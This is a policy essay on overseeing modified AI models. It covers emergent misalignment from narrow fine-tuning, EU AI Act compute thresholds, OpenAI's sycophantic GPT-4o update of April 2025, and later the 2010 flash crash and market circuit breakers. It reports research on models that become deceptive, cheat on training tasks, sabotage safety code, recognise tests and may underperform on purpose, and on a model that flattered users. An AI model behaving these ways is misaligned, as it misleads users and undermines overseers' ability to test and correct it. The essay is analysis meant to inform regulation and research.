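Stopping the training early does not help. Betley and colleagues tested an open model every ten steps and found no point at which it had learned the coding task and reliably avoided misalignment. Wang and colleagues had more success with further training. They took a version of GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

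Retraining on health advice mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code, but it did less to fix the insecure code itself. That model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of retraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that retraining on good examples usually brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

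*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is less encouraging. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to repair the model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of the length of the responses in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign the same model, repair it and misalign it again. A regulator should therefore not treat a repaired model as permanently safe, although these experiments do not show that length explains OpenAI's result.

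### What changes the size of the effect

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment many times. Edward Turner and co-authors (2025) trained models on bad medical, risky financial and reckless extreme sports advice, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a very small adjustment to a single weight matrix was enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues found it after training models on wrong advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch when screening training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

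Researchers have had more trouble predicting how strong the effect will be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reworded training prompts without changing their content and found that format alone could make a large difference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that misalignment carried over easily to new topics but much less to new kinds of task, such as critique after training on tutoring. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment mostly grew as the model fitted its training data more closely, and changing the learning schedule made little difference.

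The amount of bad data is also a poor guide to how misaligned a model becomes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of the harmful examples led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* induced the effect too, but the paper concludes that it is much more brittle than earlier work implied.

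### Does it happen in ordinary training?

Most of these datasets are artificial. Another language model wrote the bad answers, nearly every example was bad, and few companies would fine-tune a product that way. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only when at least about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

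The objection is fair about the headline rates, which don't imply that one in five answers from a typical fine-tuned product is malicious. But more realistic training has produced related problems. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported a stronger result using coding environments from the company's actual training. They first taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in these environments, and it tried to sabotage safety research code in about 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread to other misbehavior, much as presenting insecure code as a teaching request had done in the earlier experiments.

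An attacker can also choose data for its effect, so the average dataset is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate poisoning. Even if the effect is rare, it complicates certification, because a safety test covers only the weights that the evaluator tested. If brief further training can sometimes change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and nobody can predict when it will, the old test result is weak evidence about the new version.

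### One third of the original compute

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model, to document the model and meet several other duties. Another company that modifies the model may also become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, the guidelines treat the company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

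The guidelines estimate the compute of a typical language model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. One of the models Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, has about 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on roughly 23.5 trillion tokens. If each of the 6,000 insecure examples is 500 tokens long, the fine-tune uses 3 million tokens.

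| Training | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original model | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of the original | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tune on 6,000 insecure examples | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Repair with 120 secure examples | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The harmful fine-tune is about 2.6 million times too small to reach the threshold. P is the same for both rounds of training, so it cancels out, and the rule depends only on whether the modifier used more than 7.8 trillion tokens.

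A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed limit instead. For most general-purpose models, this is a third of 10²³ operations, nearly 60,000 times the compute of the insecure fine-tune. For models with systemic risk, the most capable class, it is a third of 10²⁵. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but a model fine-tuned on 3 million tokens would need about 185 quadrillion parameters to reach the higher limit.

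The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the compute criterion today and describes it as forward-looking. Compute is easy to estimate, and a low threshold would have turned thousands of small firms into providers. The Commission also gives a less convincing reason, that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. This suggests that the effects of smaller modifications are easier to foresee, but the insecure-code result came from a small modification and surprised even researchers in the field.

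In principle, the European Commission could still decide that a small fine-tune had changed a model significantly, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. However, its *General FAQ* tells companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and equates these with crossing that threshold.

### Who answers for a small change

Under the guidelines, a model modified by its original provider remains the same model, and the provider should keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a small change made by somebody else. The law firm reads them as leaving responsibility with the original provider, who may know nothing about the change. In some cases, responsibility may depend on who controls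 the weights. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's online service never holds the weights, so the Commission might attribute the change to OpenAI, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download.

The Act has a different rule for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party that modifies such a system can become its new provider if an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, regardless of how much compute the change used. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count, which resembles the FDA's approach. But in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues write that they know of no technique that can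 limit in advance how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would prefer to measure the change in behaviour, or to find easier measurements that predict it. Their favoured method compares the capabilities of the old and new models across broad areas. This would probably miss emergent misalignment, since a model can become malicious without becoming better or worse at reasoning. They recognise that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to later work.

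In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification creates or increases. This would catch their example of a company that fine-tunes a model on hate speech. It would be less reliable for fine-tuning on insecure code or lists of numbers, because someone has to think of a consequence before scanning for it.

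### Retesting after every modification

A basic retest is cheap. If a modifier asks each of the eight questions 1,000 times and the answers average 300 tokens, generating them costs $24 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Having a second model judge the answers should still leave the total below $100. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer answers. If a fifth of all answers are misaligned, a sample of 20 has about a 1% chance of containing none.

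A full evaluation of dangerous abilities and behaviour requires specialists and much longer tests. If each evaluation cost $50,000 and a popular open model had 1,000 fine-tuned descendants, testing them all would cost $50 million. A regulator could ask for the cheap test after every change, and the full evaluation only when the cheap test or the nature of the change gives cause for concern.

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the modifier test the new version in its intended setting. Keeping a copy of the base model lets investigators run the same prompt through both versions to see whether a fault was there before the modification.

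Retesting has found emergent misalignment when evaluators already had suitable questions, but it can fail badly when they don't. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment appeared in models that had shown none on the ordinary questions. A model that is misaligned only when a secret trigger is present would pass any number of tests that left the trigger out. The cheating model scored 0% on one test of misalignment but showed more deception on another.

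### Inspecting internal features

A model's features can reveal a change before its answers do. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat. In the main comparison, it correctly separated all the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones, and a single prompt could be enough to do so.

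The researchers achieved that record under favourable conditions. They had picked out the feature by studying many of the same misaligned models. They also knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that provoked it, and compared versions separated by only a short period of training. Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward case for an audit. To partly test a harder case, they left out the misalignment questions and ranked features by how they changed on the training data alone. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still ranked among the top 100, but a person would have had to recognise them as a warning. The researchers also do not know whether the later step of proving that a feature causes harm would work without those questions.

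It is also unclear what an inspector should do when a feature is active but the model's answers are all acceptable. At 5% bad data, the signal was an early warning in the sense that more such data would have caused misalignment, but the model had failed no test. Refusing to certify it because of the signal would require evidence about how often such signals precede real harm, which nobody has yet collected. The signal is better used as a reason to order more testing and a check of the training data. Cruder internal measures are less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked the size and direction of changes during training and found that they did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

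Reading one feature takes little work once the autoencoder exists, but somebody must first train an autoencoder for the base model and work out what its features mean. Reading features also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of an online service do not have. Users of open models do have access, but a small firm is unlikely to have the expertise. Regulators could ask the original developer to publish an autoencoder and a list of worrying features along with the weights, so that those who modify the model could run the check themselves. After extensive fine-tuning, the features may no longer fit the model, in which case the developer would have to supply a new set.

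## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a change that passed its tests

Retesting a modified model helps only if the tests measure the behaviour that has changed. In April 2025 a new version of GPT‑4o did well in OpenAI's usual checks, and the company released it to users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company explained what had happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

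Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to seek people's approval even when that makes its answers worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as exploiting quirks of their human raters, so that answers look better without being better. According to OpenAI, the April version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

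### The checks and the doubts

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update changed how the model used user feedback, its memory of a user's earlier conversations, and more recent data.

The combined model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI's safety tests mainly checked whether the model might help malicious users. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and compared ratings and patterns of use. The trial users liked the new version. Four employees told the New York Times that users were also more likely to return to it daily (*What OpenAI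 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, republished by Khaleej Times).

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought that this one felt slightly off. The company wrote that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. The employees, however, said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised that discussion in the formal review, but they differ on whether OpenAI missed the problem or its managers overruled a warning about it.

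The explanations for the release differ in a similar way. OpenAI attributed its decision to the positive response from trial users, while The Decoder reports that management put engagement first. Since the trial measured engagement as well as approval, both explanations may describe the same reasoning. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discourages it.

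The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough complaints and internal data to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How useful changes combined badly

OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

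A simplified calculation shows how changes that look harmless alone can do this. Suppose that a model can answer a question candidly or flatteringly, and that the two answers start out equally likely. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, training settles at

flattering answers / candid answers = e^(−m/β)

where m is the candid answer's lead in total reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Let β be 0.2, let the candid answer start with a lead of 1.0, and let each of three changes reduce that lead by 0.4.

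| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

In this invented example, testing each change separately would show flattery rising by about four percentage points. Adding the three increases would give a forecast of about 13% for the combined model, far below the true figure. OpenAI has not published its own numbers, but it did evaluate the combined model, so a test that counted flattering answers could have caught such a jump.

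### Training and testing on the same ratings

OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update trained the model on such ratings too. A model trained to get approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved, so the A/B test was a weak independent check on the training.

Training on ratings also creates a feedback loop. Users rate the model's answers, the ratings change the model, and the changed model affects who uses it and how they rate it. Suppose 60 of 100 users approve of flattering answers and 40 dislike them. If half of those 40 stop using the product, approval rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. Training on the new ratings will then push the model further towards flattery.

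A rating also records a reaction at one moment. Someone who hears that their plan to leave a steady job is brilliant may press thumbs-up that evening and regret it six months later, but the rating will not reflect that regret. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would be an improvement, but its value depends on how satisfaction is measured. Daily return is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and the flattering version did better on that measure too. A signal that does not depend on users' approval, such as an expert's judgement of whether the advice was sound, limits the feedback loop better. OpenAI's accounts describe one cycle of that loop and give no figures for how strongly repeated cycles would amplify flattery.

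### Promises, lawsuits and state officials

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. These commitments were voluntary, and there was no outside body to verify them. OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* lists tests for breaches of the Model Spec but does not mention sycophancy or give an example of a launch that such a test stopped.

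Users went back to a March version that also had sycophancy problems, The Decoder notes. In October 2025 OpenAI added stricter safeguards to the newer GPT-5 but also brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* counted at least 18 related lawsuits over GPT-4o in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. The mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025 aged 24, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts over 18 months. In Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026), Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o sustained a delusion for weeks and that he then attempted suicide. The April version was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for harm that built up over 18 months. The suits challenge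 GPT-4o's design and the testing before its original launch, and rolling back to an earlier GPT-4o addressed neither.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and demanded more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. President Trump was then planning an order to stop states from regulating AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight did not wait for federal AI rules.

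According to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by hurting children and deceiving adults. Opacity is less of an obstacle to the deception claim than to the remedy. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew, without understanding the model's weights. But the states also want court orders that change how ChatGPT treats young users, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) explains, and a judge who orders a chatbot to stop reinforcing delusions will need a way to test whether it has stopped. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls and other protections for minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. No court has yet upheld the states' allegations.

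### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Even a company that tests for the right behaviour can try only a small sample of situations. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, that limit still allows about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering it to three would take ten million trials without a failure.

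The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises every failure. If the scoring method catches only a fraction d of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(d × n). If d is 10%, the same 10,000 trials are consistent with up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. If d is zero, no number of trials sets any limit. OpenAI was close to this position in April 2025. Flattery was common enough for the public to notice within a weekend, so the company needed a test that counted flattery as a failure rather than a larger sample.

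Rare dangers call for a different remedy. Targeted tests are far more efficient than random sampling for any danger that somebody has thought of. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in a manic episode, and that the model reinforces the person's delusions in a tenth of those conversations. An evaluator who draws 10,000 conversations at random has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. An evaluator who writes 30 realistic test conversations for this situation has only a 4% chance of missing the fault.

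Longer conversations can unfold in many more ways. If a user could take each turn in ten meaningfully different ways, a 20-turn conversation would have 10²⁰ possible paths. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Lines's complaint describes weeks of conversation, which a single-prompt test could not reproduce.

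### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that test conditions match real use. That assumption is weaker if a model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five closed questions about where a transcript came from and used the share of "test" answers as the transcript's score. The area under the curve, also used in the sepsis studies, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

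Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured what a model can recognise when prompted, but not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading internal activations could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also included unprompted suspicions of being tested, more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company's internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier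 models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. This is a serious gap because a regulator needs to know whether the test results are too favourable and by how much.

Tests can understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model may break a rule in a simulation because nothing there has consequences. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its absolute rates were inaccurate. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately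 underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, in which case a low score would not show that the ability is missing.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, argued in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave, so tracking what AI agents do in use and investigating incidents afterwards matter more than ever. But the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Monitoring therefore cannot simply replace tests where they are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine tests with reviews of how their models behave in training and internal use. Testing also carries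 risks, as the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face showed.

### Releasing in stages and going back

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. In 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a first stage of 1% would have covered five million people. If a fault seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, it would harm about 50 people a week in that stage, compared with 5,000 in a full release. Those 50 cases would be enough to reveal a pattern if someone found them.

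OpenAI first tested the update on a small group of users, but it measured mostly approval and use. A longer trial would probably have produced more favorable results on the same measures. The fault came to light when many users complained and explained what bothered them, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts don't capture. A useful first stage would therefore include open-ended reports and a review of sampled conversations, subject to privacy rules. It should also last as long as the harm takes to develop. Users can notice absurd praise within a weekend, but growing dependence on the chatbot may take months to show.

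Testers' doubts could also be a reason to delay a release, depending on how often those doubts are wrong. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31% chance of being bad, up from 10%. That would justify a week's delay and a new test aimed at whatever bothered them, but not abandoning the update. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the warning of April 2025 was.

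Monitoring a chatbot after release is harder than monitoring many medical devices. A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis alert with the patient's diagnosis, but OpenAI rarely learns whether its chatbot's advice about a marriage turned out well. To make its pre-launch tests more realistic, the company now also takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. These tests cannot show how the original user would have responded to a different answer, so they can miss a feedback loop that develops between the user and the chatbot.

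Rollback was the most successful intervention in this case. It worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, still had the previous version and was willing to use it. A regulator could require these conditions without understanding the model, and could also make the company state in advance which findings would stop a release. Rollback is less useful when the earlier version shares the fault, as GPT-4o's March version partly did, and it cannot undo a decision someone has already made on the model's advice.

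A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights, because downloaded copies keep working. It also cannot see how those copies are behaving. Any staging therefore has to come before publication. The developer could run the model as an online service for several months, fix the problems users find, and only then publish the weights. If faults appeared after other people fine-tuned the published model, the developer still could not recall it.

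## The 2010 flash crash and the trading halts that followed

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in half an hour, too fast for any official to intervene. By comparison, OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Stock exchanges handle such rapid crashes with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. A circuit breaker acts on a whole system of interacting programs and works without anyone having to understand each one.

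### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Their staffs reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about Greek debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

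At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), and Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took 20 minutes.

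High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down stock prices too. The high-frequency traders had soon bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini fell 3% in those four minutes. Trading volume surged, so the selling program sold faster.

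In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely back and forth among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy had dropped to $58 million, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price beyond a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades until it reopened trading with an auction. Prices steadied and then rose.

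Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' own programs paused automatically, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Many firms offered to buy less, and a significant number withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers had posted far from the real price to meet their duty to quote. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

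Each firm's pause was prudent for that firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers everyone else relied on. The futures exchange's pause instead stopped buyers and sellers at once and gave new buyers time to arrive.

### The part played by high-frequency traders

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, using records that identified more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour before the crash. As prices fell, the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes stayed much the same as on the earlier days.

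High-frequency traders and slower intermediaries usually held few contracts, which left little room for a large seller. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000. According to the regulators, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought between 2:32 and 2:45. Much of the difference went to arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

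High-frequency traders were also quick to trade ahead of price changes. On the three earlier days, they sold 34% of the contracts that went to buyers with standing offers, but 55% of the last 100 such contracts before a price drop. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the published version includes only the narrower finding that their trading pattern did not change. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show how many offers to buy these firms withdrew.

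Other researchers emphasise different causes. David Easley and co-authors found that trading had become unusually risky for market makers hours before the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. The data company Nanex disputes the regulators' account of the large order, arguing that the seller never submitted orders designed to execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, however, found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which are designed to do so. In 2015 American prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but he had switched off the program that placed those orders a few minutes before the steepest fall.

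The large order is a plausible trigger but not a sufficient cause, because its effect depended on how many buyers were left. Traders had run two sell programs of equal or greater size in the previous 12 months without such a crash. In this case, the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the market hit bottom, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

### Two reasonable rules

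Inspecting each trader's rules separately would not have shown how the rules worked together. An inspector with the source code could have confirmed that the selling program limited itself to 9% of trading, a common way to stop one order from dominating a market. Another could have confirmed that a high-frequency trader never built up a dangerous holding.

A simplified calculation shows the feedback loop. Let B be the volume that other investors trade each minute, and suppose that high-frequency traders resell each of the program's contracts m times before it reaches a lasting buyer. Then

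next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × this minute's volume

and volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + m)), which has the same form as the formula for cascades.

| Resales per contract (m) | Total volume | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × B | 0.10 × B |
| 5 | 2.2 × B | 0.20 × B |
| 9 | 10 × B | 0.90 × B |

If each contract were resold 11 times, trading volume and the program's sales would grow every minute until the order ran out. The number of resales does not appear in the selling program's code, because it depends on other firms' programs and on how many buyers keep the contracts they buy. An inspector could reasonably have objected that the program ignored price, and a minimum price would have limited the damage. But to learn how serious the flaw was, someone would have had to simulate the programs together in a market with few buyers.

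### Price bands, new halts and a record of orders

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not halt trading during the flash crash. Its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by at most 9.16%, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010). The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) shows that the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m., so even a slightly deeper fall at 2:45 p.m. would not have triggered it.

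Since 2013, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close has halted all share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The SEC also banned stub quotes. It approved trial pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and their replacement, a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down, in May 2012, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

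For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. Suppose many sellers arrive and the best remaining buyer offers $36. In 2010 an order to sell at any price would have gone through at $36, and the next one perhaps at a penny. Now the sellers' orders wait at $38. If buyers take all of them within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the exchange pauses the share for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* notes that, unlike an immediate pause, this lets trading return to normal as soon as buyers appear.

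The band moves with the average, so it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that loses 1.5% of its value every minute stays about 3.7% below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the 5% band, even though it loses 20% in 15 minutes. This is deliberate, because a steady fall gives buyers time to respond and may reflect real news.

The SEC also ordered a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders and trades in shares and listed options. Regulators had taken nearly five months to reconstruct half an hour of trading in 2010. The database should make the next investigation faster, but brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. It also does not cover futures, where the 2010 crash began.

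### August 2015 and March 2020

The price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts on 24 August 2015. The main S&P 500 fund had already fallen more than 5% before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts affected just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of more than three each. About 80% of such products had none. Many of the shares the funds held had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, which made the funds hard to value. The late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly although all of those shares had opened on time.

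The market-wide circuit breaker should have halted trading that morning but did not. According to the SEC staff's summary, republished in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their home exchange. If 30% of an index still shows no change and the other 70% has fallen 7.5%, the index appears to have fallen only 5.25%. The official index fell 5.2%, while the main fund tracking it fell 7.8%. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, so the faulty measurement may, by luck, have prevented an unnecessary halt.

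In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days. The percentages below are falls from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But control was less centralised than it looked, because the Chicago futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading manually about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had traded.

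The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system. In their charts, price swings in most groups of securities settled at the level typical of that turbulent spring, but their conclusions compare that level with calm January. The more informative *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile and trading more expensive just after markets reopened, but that the halts also increased purchases of the shares that had fallen most.

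### Whether limits attract prices

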